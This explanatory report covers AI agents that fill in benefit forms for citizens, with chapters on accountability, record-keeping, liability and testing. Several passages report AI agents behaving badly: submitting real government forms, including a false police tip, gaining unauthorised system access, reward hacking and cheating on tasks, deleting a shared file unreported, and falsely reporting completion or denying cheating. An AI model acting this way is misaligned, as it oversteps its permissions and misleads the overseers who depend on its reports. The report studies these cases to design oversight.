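Benefits offices in Australia and the Netherlands have turned doubtful records into debts. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income recipients reported every two weeks with annual tax office figures. If a recipient didn't supply other evidence, the software often spread the annual income evenly over the year and treated any difference from the reported amounts as under-reported pay.

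This method would have accused Marta of the wrong thing. Suppose she worked 16 hours a week for half a year at £192 a week, then 24 hours for the other half at £288. Her average over the year is £240 a week. For the months before her hours rose, when she had correctly reported £192, the method would treat her as having hidden £48 a week. At 65p in the pound, that produces a false debt of about £811. For the months after the change, the office held the wrong figure of £266, but the check would miss the error because the average is lower than that.

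Robodebt also put the burden of proof on the recipient. People had to find payslips, sometimes several years old, to show that they didn't owe the money. Many either couldn't find them or paid because they assumed the government's records were right. The Federal Court of Australia later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Appeals helped individuals but didn't stop the scheme. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that hears benefit cases set aside debts based on averaging. The department didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court or change its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no way to know that its members were rejecting the method. The government gave up averaging only in November 2019, when it was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

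The Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or wrongly demanded that they repay childcare allowances. It could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill. The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, so parents who appealed usually lost. The tax office also used software to select applications for closer checks, and one factor in the software's risk score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

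The Dutch tax office once suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the allowances of a few hundred families who used it, many of whom had done nothing wrong. If an office found errors in many of Tilia's renewals, it might likewise suspend payments to every Tilia customer. It should instead hold Tilia to account and keep paying each claimant unless it has evidence against that person.

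The two scandals suggest rules for handling agent errors. The office should have to prove the debt from records for the weeks in question, and it should pause deductions while a person reviews the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before an agency stops welfare payments. Reducing payments to recover a debt is less drastic, but it can have the same effect on someone with no savings. Appeal rulings also need to reach the people who run the system, so that the office doesn't keep using a rejected method in thousands of other cases.

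But older systems are only a partial guide. Robodebt applied one written rule to everyone, and a lawyer could show that the rule was wrong. Rystrøm and colleagues would class it as a hand-coded system, a type that is easier to trace but can spread responsibility among officials and programmers. An agent built on a language model may read one four-week payslip correctly and the next one wrongly, so studying its instructions won't reveal each error. Recipients also didn't choose Robodebt and could direct their complaints at the state. In Marta's case, the mistake began with a company she hired, and the state's claim against her is arithmetically correct. Proof will depend much more on records of what happened in her case.

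### Receipts, logs and who can read them

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) draws on research that divides accountability into three phases. Someone gives an account of what they did, the person entitled to that account questions it, and a judgement follows. Marta can't question anything until she has the account, and Tilia may no longer be able to give one. Tilia deletes payslips and claims after 30 days, which protects Marta's privacy but removes the evidence five months before the office finds the overpayment.

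She therefore needs a receipt that she keeps herself, and both Tilia and the office need records that match it.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains | What it would show about the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Marta | The form as sent, the payslip, the screen she approved, the time and the office's confirmation | She supplied a payslip dated for four weeks |
| Agent's log | Tilia | The mandate, the software and model versions, each document opened, each value taken from it and each request sent | The agent copied £1,152 and never compared the dates |
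| Decision record | Benefits office | The data received, the version of the rules applied and the calculation | The office converted £1,152 × 12 ÷ 52 correctly |

The log should record what the agent saw and did as it happened, because a language model's later explanation may be convincing without describing what led to the error. Cranefield and Oren set out a research programme for software agents that give and demand accounts themselves. This could eventually help Tilia's agent answer the office's questions, but Marta would still need a company or public body that stands behind the agent and could pay her.

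The rule version matters because benefit rules change every year. If the office recalculated Marta's award using next year's rates, it could wrongly conclude that she owed money. The decision record should let an independent adviser apply the same rules to the same data and get the same result.

Not everyone should see all the records. Marta should be able to read all three and share them with an adviser. The office needs the form, the mandate and the part of the log that concerns the disputed figure, but not her private conversation with the agent about whether to work more hours. A tribunal could order Tilia to disclose more if the dispute required it. Tilia needs the office's calculation only if Marta wants its help or claims compensation.

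Any party could be tempted to alter a record after a dispute begins. One protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. Each entry in Tilia's log includes the hash of the entry before it. If Tilia later changed "£1,152, dates not checked" to "£1,152, user confirmed monthly", that entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

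Tilia could get round this by recalculating every later hash, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest one. When the agent submits the form, it can send that hash to the office, which can include it in a digitally signed receipt for Marta. Six months later, her adviser recalculates the hashes from Tilia's log and compares the result with the receipt. This reveals changes made after submission, but not a false entry made at the time or a step that Tilia never logged. The office's own record of incoming requests would expose some missing steps.

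These records have to outlast the period in which the office can reclaim money. The EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, about as long as it took to discover Marta's overpayment. Tilia could delete most personal data after 30 days if Marta has a complete receipt. Some people lose files or change phones, so the office should also keep a copy in her account.

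### Finding errors that nobody complains about

The office found Marta's error because it had tax data to compare with her form. Other errors may affect an office or a third person who doesn't know that an agent was involved. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several such cases, in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that some of them involved websites run by US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

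Two cases closely resemble a failed delegation. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted forms because it expected one more confirmation page. A citizen who asked an agent only to prepare a benefit form could find that it had submitted it.

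In the most serious-looking case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police website. It had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip described a sighting of someone matching the suspect's description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions ruled out some actions, such as logging in, but not submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

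The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in the website's records, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

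Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days after it was sent, and the notice followed nine days later, 81 days after the tip. A reporting deadline alone would therefore have changed little. The EU AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it, and Anthropic would have met that limit. The larger failure was that nobody promptly checked what the model had sent. An operator of agents that deal with government should compare its logs each day with the forms it meant to send.

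In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members also complained that Anthropic had declined to provide information they had requested.

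Voluntary disclosure lets the company decide when to look for errors and how much to report. A duty to report would reduce that freedom, but it could also punish only the companies that search for errors. Anthropic withheld most organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and a public register would need similar exceptions. A better rule would require every operator to monitor submissions, notify the affected office within days and publish the number of errors by type. The office would then tell the citizens concerned, including those who lost nothing, because they may have made plans based on a wrong record.

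Anthropic stopped the test that produced the tip, added another check for future tests and cut off internet access for its internal evaluations. An agent that serves citizens cannot be cut off in this way because it has to reach the office's website. The office therefore needs its own means of stopping errors, such as a label on every submission made by an agent and a period in which the citizen can withdraw it. A spam filter is a poor substitute because the filter that caught the false tip could also discard a genuine claim, and the claimant might hear about it only after missing the deadline.

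### Who should pay

Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy from research on public services: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the person harmed and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. Correcting Marta's record takes one phone call. Deciding on punishment and compensation is harder, and each of the main proposals has a serious weakness.

The simplest proposal is to charge no penalty when a citizen makes an error in good faith through an agent. British tax law similarly lets taxpayers avoid a penalty for a human agent's mistake if they show that they took reasonable care. But people could hide income and blame the software. A receipt largely addresses this problem, because it shows whether Marta uploaded the right payslip or typed in a false figure. The rule is still only a partial solution, because it leaves her with the debt, the bank charges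 and the lost time.

Making the provider liable puts the cost on the party best able to prevent the error. Tilia can protect every customer by adding one date check, so that they don't each have to learn the rule. If the provider had to pay only when the citizen proved negligence, few people would claim, so a fixed payment for each confirmed error would work better. But strict liability might lead Tilia to refuse people with irregular pay or several jobs, who need the most help. Cranefield and Oren cite research showing that people who expect to answer for their actions become more cautious. A charity that offers a free agent might withdraw it after one large claim.

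Compulsory insurance would pay claimants even if Tilia went bankrupt. Suppose agents submit 100,000 renewals a year, 2% contain an error, and each error costs the claimant £60 on top of any debt. The losses would total £120,000 a year, or £1.20 per renewal, which most providers could afford. But one faulty update can cause many errors at once. If it made 20% of a month's renewals wrong, about 1,700 people would lose about £100,000 in total. Several companies may also use the same model, so an insurer could face claims from all of them at once. Until insurers have reliable error rates, they may charge too much or refuse cover, and a rule that admits only insured agents would then exclude small charities.

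Under a state guarantee, the office would compensate the claimant quickly and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The citizen wouldn't have to work out whether Tilia or its model supplier caused the error. Taxpayers could end up paying for private companies' mistakes, especially if the companies were abroad or insolvent. The office would also judge claims that it had to pay, including some about its own agent. The Dutch government promised €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare scandal, but many waited years to be compensated for their full losses. A guarantee would need a short deadline and an independent body to hear disputes.

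For a government-run agent, a state guarantee is the obvious choice, because the state already controls the software and the records. For personal agents, it is probably best to make the provider liable and require it to carry insurance, with a fund that pays when neither the provider nor its insurer does. Motor insurance works this way in many countries, where a fund compensates people hit by uninsured drivers. The state could pay the premiums of approved charities, which would cost it less than dealing with the errors of people who have no help. Under either arrangement, users who acted in good faith should face no penalty, and the office should collect any debt in instalments that leave them enough to live on.

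To prevent a repeat, the office needs to look for other people with the same error. There are 13 four-week periods in a year, so anyone whose agent mistook four weeks' pay for a month's has reported exactly 12/13 of their real income. The office can search its tax data for claimants whose earnings are about 8.3% higher than the figure Tilia's agent reported. If it finds 300 of them, it should treat them as a single fault, correct their awards together and charge Tilia for the harm.

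## What evidence would justify relying on the agent

By the time an office finds 300 claimants with Marta's error, it is too late to spare any of them a debt. Tests before launch could have revealed the fault, but only if they included people paid every four weeks and compared each award with the correct amount.

### What a service has to show

Citizens need evidence of five things before they rely on an agent for consequential tasks. For each, a service can easily publish a weaker figure instead.

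| What to show | How to measure it on benefit renewals | Weaker figure |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcomes on real cases | Specialists work out the right award and compare it with the one paid | Share of forms the office accepted |
| Consistency | Run each claim several times and count the claims that come out right every time | Average success over all runs |
| Truthful reports | Compare the agent's account of its work with the office's records | Share of tasks the agent marked as complete |
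| Safe failure | Supply blurred payslips and missing facts, and count how often the agent stops and asks | Share of enquiries closed without staff |
| Similar results for different people | Count errors separately for people with low literacy, disabilities or irregular pay | One average for everyone |

*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate a web browser, gives an example of safe failure. A user told the agent to fill in and submit a feedback form but left out a comment that the form required. The agent asked for the comment, entered the reply word for word and submitted the form. This example shows that an agent can fail safely, but a benefits office would need to know how often it does.

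An average can hide serious problems for a small group. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals, and 500 of them come from people with irregular pay. If it gets 99% of the ordinary renewals right and 80% of the irregular ones, its overall accuracy is about 98%, but 100 of its 195 errors affect the 5% of users with irregular pay. The office should also count people who gave up before submitting, perhaps because the agent didn't work with their screen reader, since abandoned claims don't show up as wrong awards.

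### What existing tests leave out

AI developers usually compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses research on public administration and automation to work out what a benchmark must contain to be useful to a public body. The benchmark should test a whole process, in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The tasks should be realistic, and either done by public bodies or subject to the same legal demands. The results should include the cost of running the agent and a measure of fairness between groups.

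The first criterion matters most for Marta because her error arose while the form was being prepared, and a test of the office's calculation would have missed it. Rystrøm and colleagues note that studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and similar failures often attribute them to too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps before and after it.

One review used an AI model to classify more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks and found no benchmark that met all of the review's criteria. Only eight tested a whole process specific to the public sector, and those covered court administration, climate finance, logistics and security. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

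The researchers checked the model's classification by labelling 54 papers by hand, and the two sets of labels agreed poorly on whether a benchmark tested a process. They argue that the model is unlikely to have overlooked a complete benchmark because it accepted papers more readily than people did. It did so on process and realism, but on public-sector relevance it accepted only 15% of papers where people accepted 24%, so it may have missed a few relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably still holds, because the model's labels matched the hand labels much better on cost and fairness, and almost no paper reported both.

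Several newer tests are closer to government services. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) uses 2,781 pages of GOV.UK to test how well AI models answer citizens' questions. *CLAIRE* (2026) covers administrative forms in healthcare and reports both how accurate the software's entries are and how it checks and carries them out. A benefits office could copy that approach.

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a World Bank study of 166 countries, has the widest scope. Chatbots answered questions about 20 public services in each country, and agents tried to reach the official service for obtaining a birth certificate, or a passport as a fallback. The chatbots scored higher than the agents in every country. Agents were scored on reaching the service, so their scores don't show whether they could submit a correct application. The chatbots' scores depended partly on whether official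 sources supported their answers. *RADAR* did not check the answers against the actual rules because doing so for every service and country would have taken too much work.

None of these tests measures whether a benefit claim led to the right award, so an office would have to build its own test. Rystrøm and colleagues advise public bodies to treat each missing criterion as a limit on what they can conclude from a benchmark score.

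### What GOV.UK Chat's 90% means

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics for the UK government's question-answering tool, up from 76% in the earliest measurement.

Subject specialists and automated tools scored the answers. The Government Digital Service (GDS) says the tools include language models that act as judges, but it doesn't say how much of the 90% figure depends on their scores. AI judges can disagree considerably. In RADAR, two of them scored the same 6,594 chatbot answers out of 10, and their scores were within one point of each other only 48% of the time.

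An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many of the answers that failed had covered only part of the question. The tool therefore gave false information in fewer than one answer in ten, but GDS does not break the failures down. An incomplete answer about opening hours and a wrong answer about capital gains tax each count as one failure, although only the second could lead to a tax penalty.

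GDS scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs in its web pilot and reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in its later app pilot. It doesn't say which sample produced the 90%, but the margin of error would be only about two percentage points with either one. The margin is much larger for a single topic. If 50 of the questions were about changes in earnings and 45 of the answers were accurate, the true rate for that topic could plausibly be between about 80% and 96%.

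Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, so the share of inaccurate answers fell from 24% to 10%. GDS credits its data scientists and better AI models. It doesn't say whether both measurements used the same questions, so some of the gain could come from a change in the test. The tool answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers only questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions received an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

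Even a perfect score for answering questions would be weak evidence that an agent can complete tasks correctly. Guidance is the same for everyone, so a specialist can check an answer against the page it came from. An agent also has to find facts about one person, interpret them and enter them in the right place. GOV.UK Chat could correctly tell Marta to report her monthly pay, and an agent running on the same model could then enter four weeks' pay instead. Omissions are also more serious on a form because they may delay her claim, whereas an incomplete answer can still help her.

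### How many cases are enough

Suppose a benefits office wants to be 95% confident that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one renewal in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.999ⁿ. The office needs enough cases to push that chance down to 5%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

It therefore needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. One error raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. When a test has no errors, dividing three by the number of cases gives the highest plausible error rate.

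| Cases without an error | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

During the GOV.UK Chat pilots, people tried 508 times to trick the tool into giving a harmful or inappropriate answer, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt. By the rule of three, that result is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6% for similar attempts. Determined attackers would also change their methods, so the true risk could be higher.

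Small pilots are especially likely to miss rare, severe mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a £20 mistake in 2% of renewals and a £5,000 mistake in 0.1% of them. The small mistakes cost claimants an average of 40p per renewal, and the large ones cost £5. A pilot with 200 people would probably include about four small mistakes, but there is an 82% chance that it would include no large ones. In that case, the office would estimate the average harm at about 40p, when the true figure is £5.40. In a million renewals, about 1,000 people would lose £5,000 each.

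Even a large random sample can contain too few unusual cases. If one claimant in 50 is paid every four weeks, 3,000 random renewals include only about 60 such people. Even if the agent got all 60 renewals right, its error rate for that group could still be almost 5%. The office should therefore include more people with irregular pay, several jobs or a carer who handles their claim. For the worst errors, such as sending money to the wrong account, it is safer to block the action in the mandate than to rely on tests to show that the agent will never take it.

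Consistency needs a separate test. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸). If Marta renewed twice a year, she would have a 57% chance of at least one wrong renewal within four years.

Another agent could have the same 90% average but always get people on monthly pay right and always get the one in ten on four-weekly pay wrong. Nine claimants in ten would have all eight renewals done correctly, and the tenth would have all eight done wrongly. This agent is worse for people on four-weekly pay, but its fault is easier to find and fix, and the office could exclude those claimants until it was fixed. Running each test case eight times would tell the two agents apart. The first would get about 43% of the cases right every time. The second would get 90% right every time and the other 10% wrong every time.

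### How often people get it wrong without an agent

Marta might also have made a mistake if she had filled in the form herself, and officials make mistakes too. In Britain, a specialist team checks a sample of benefit claims every year. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that 3.2% of benefit spending in 2025–26, or £9.9 billion, was overpaid. Fraud accounted for 2.2 percentage points, claimants' mistakes for 0.6 and officials' mistakes for 0.4. Officials' mistakes also led to underpayments of 0.4% of spending, or £1.2 billion.

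Claimants lose more when they fail to report something that would raise their benefit, such as a higher rent. The Department for Work and Pensions counts this separately because claimants aren't legally entitled to the extra money until they report the change. Its *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) puts the amount at £3.7 billion.

| Benefit | Claims overpaid or underpaid, including fraud | Claims that would pay more if the claimant reported accurately |
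|---|---|---|
| Universal credit | 24 in 100 | About 10 in 100 |
| Pension credit | 37 in 100 | 13 in 100 |
| Housing benefit | 18 in 100 | About 10 in 100 |
| State pension | 7 in 100 | 0 in 100 |

Underpayments and unreported changes together cost claimants about £4.9 billion, while honest mistakes by claimants and officials led to roughly £3 billion in overpayments. An agent that reminded people to report a rent rise could therefore help many claimants and prevent debts like Marta's.

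The US federal government measures how accurately states award food assistance under a programme called SNAP. The agriculture department, USDA (2026), reported an error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, above the 6% threshold set by Congress. The rate counts overpayments and underpayments together, which were worth $10.1 billion. It was 10.93% a year earlier, according to USDA (2025), which describes it as a measure of accuracy, not fraud. States review about 50,000 case files a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. These samples are much larger than those in most AI pilots.

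An agent that gets 10% of renewals wrong isn't necessarily an improvement, even though 24% of universal credit claims are wrong now. The 24% includes fraud, which a more accurate form-filler wouldn't prevent. It also includes every mistake still affecting a claim, such as changes the claimant never reported, while the agent's 10% covers a single form. If the agent made new mistakes at that rate at every renewal, it could soon leave more claims wrong than there are now.

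The share of claims that are overpaid also differs widely from the share of money. In universal credit, 21 in 100 claims are overpaid, but the overpayments come to 8.5% of spending. For its latest estimates of unfulfilled eligibility in housing benefit, the department checked only pension-age claims and reused earlier results for people of Marta's age. Unaided claims are far from perfect, so an agent doesn't have to be perfect either. To learn whether an agent does better, the office has to compare similar people doing the same task in the same months, with and without an agent.

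### Checking what the agent reports

An agent may also meet its target in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A benefits agent trained to get forms accepted might upload an old payslip to satisfy a required field and then report that the renewal went through.

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

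*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) includes a scenario close to ordinary office work, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The user would have seen only that there was more space.

Even 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million renewals, but nobody knows whether the rates carry over to government forms. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The same model has an 11% probability of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written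 policy on conflicts of interest. An office could use these scores to rule out the worst models, but it would still need to measure cheating on its own forms.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them took banned shortcuts. When researchers later asked the models about it, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute used an automated monitor to detect the cheating, and because the monitor may have missed some cases, it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

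An agent's report can also be wrong without any cheating. *WebPageBench* (2026) compares what agents did on 152 web tasks with whether they signalled that they had finished. One agent setup signalled completion on every task, but the checks confirmed only about 59% of them. Some agents that work from screenshots made the opposite mistake, giving no completion signal on between one in nine and one in four of their successful tasks. A claimant whose agent failed to report that it had sent the renewal might send it again.

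The evidence of success therefore has to come from outside the agent. In a trial, the office can run the agent on a practice copy of its system and read the resulting record. In real use, the office can send Marta a receipt showing the pay figure and period it received, and compare a random sample of forms with tax data.

### From past cases to a full launch

An office can build up evidence in stages, first testing the agent on claims the office has already decided, where the agent's mistakes can't hurt anyone. Specialists should recalculate the correct award for each claim, because some past decisions will be wrong. Software could help find those wrong decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a method for comparing California's official notices about food assistance with the state's written eligibility rules.

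The office must remove the original decision from each file before the test, because an agent that found the old award letter could copy the answer. NIST found that agents sometimes solved test tasks by using information they wouldn't have in a realistic setting. The office should also keep its test cases private, as Gray Swan does, so that they stay out of the data used to train new models. Past files are still an incomplete test because they leave out people who gave up before applying, and clean scans of payslips are easier to read than the photos some applicants would send.

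In supervised use, the agent prepares real renewals and a trained staff member checks each one before submitting it. Officials tend to accept what the machine proposes, so for a random sample they should complete the form themselves before seeing the agent's version. At 20 minutes each, checking 3,000 renewals takes 1,000 hours. That is a lot of work for one office, but several could share it if they used the same agent and form. Before the trial starts, the office should set the conditions that would end it, such as a single change of bank details without the claimant's permission.

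Supervision can show how often the agent is wrong, but not whether claimants are better off with it. People who volunteer to use an agent may have simpler claims or better digital skills than those who don't. A randomised rollout removes this difference by offering the agent to claimants chosen by lottery, while everyone else keeps the existing form and phone line. A specialist team then checks a sample of awards in both groups.

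Suppose that 5% of unaided renewals lead to a wrong award and the agent would cut this to 3%. The office would need about 1,500 checked renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of those offered the agent used it, the rate in their group would fall only to 4%, and the office would need about 6,700 in each group. It should still compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't, because people who choose to use the agent may differ from those who don't. The follow-up has to last longer than six months, since Marta's renewal would have counted as a success in a shorter trial.

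After launch, the office should regularly publish the number of wrong awards by size and claimant group, along with missed deadlines, appeals and the time taken to correct mistakes. Appeal figures alone can mislead. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals and a random check of 1,000 finds 30 wrong awards, which suggests about 300 among all the renewals. If only 12 people appealed, most of those affected either hadn't noticed the error or hadn't challenged it.

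An outside auditor should then draw its own sample. Britain's benefit payments already go through a similar process. The National Audit Office, the country's public spending watchdog, refused to give the Department for Work and Pensions a clean opinion on its 2024–25 accounts because of fraud and error, the 37th year this had happened (*DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*). Its *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) contains another qualified opinion. The auditor's persistence is reassuring, but 37 years of warnings also show that an audit can reveal a problem without ending it. An auditor of agents would therefore need the backing of someone with the power to suspend a service.

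This evidence applies only to the version that the office tested. GDS built GOV.UK Chat so that it can switch to new AI models as they appear, and other operators will want to do the same. A new version can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Suppose the old version got 2,910 of 3,000 test renewals right and the new one gets 2,940. Of the new version's 60 errors, 25 could be in renewals that the old version handled correctly. If most of those 25 belong to people on four-weekly pay, the upgrade would harm them. The office should therefore compare the two versions case by case. It should also retest the agent when the form or the benefit rules change, and put it back under supervision after a major change.

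A company such as Tilia can't carry out this programme alone, because only the office knows which awards turned out wrong. The office could give companies and charities a practice copy of its system with invented claimants, and report error rates to each of them after launch. It would then have comparable figures for personal agents and its own agent, and could publish both.

### What services publish now

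Current figures mostly measure use, speed and satisfaction.

| Service | Published figures | What they don't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | A million users within a week of its launch in the app | How many requests it handled wrongly |
| TAMM, Abu Dhabi | 92.5% satisfaction; over 1.9 million cases completed through conversational AI | How many of those cases were right |
| AI Government24, South Korea | 54.9% of recommended services led to an application | Whether it recommended the right service |
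| GOV.UK Chat, UK | 90% accuracy; 88% of in-scope questions answered; 73% of surveyed app users found it useful | What happened to people who acted on wrong answers |

Ukraine's digital ministry also reports that an earlier AI assistant in Diia's support service closes more than 90% of enquiries and replies within five seconds, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026). razomua.media notes that the ministry publishes neither an error rate for the agent nor a way to appeal its decisions. These gaps matter less for certificates than they would for a benefit claim.

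GDS is the most open of the four about mistakes. It publishes an accuracy rate, its sample sizes and what it counts as inaccurate. Once it offers an agent that submits forms, it will also need to publish what happened to the claims the agent submitted.

Britain's benefit statistics could include those results, but at present would not show them separately. The Department for Work and Pensions sorts each overpayment into fraud, claimant error or official error. Marta gave the office inaccurate information without intending to deceive it, so her overpayment would probably count as claimant error, along with mistakes by people who filled in the form alone. If the office labelled every submission made through an agent, the department could count errors in those submissions separately and compare the two error rates each year.
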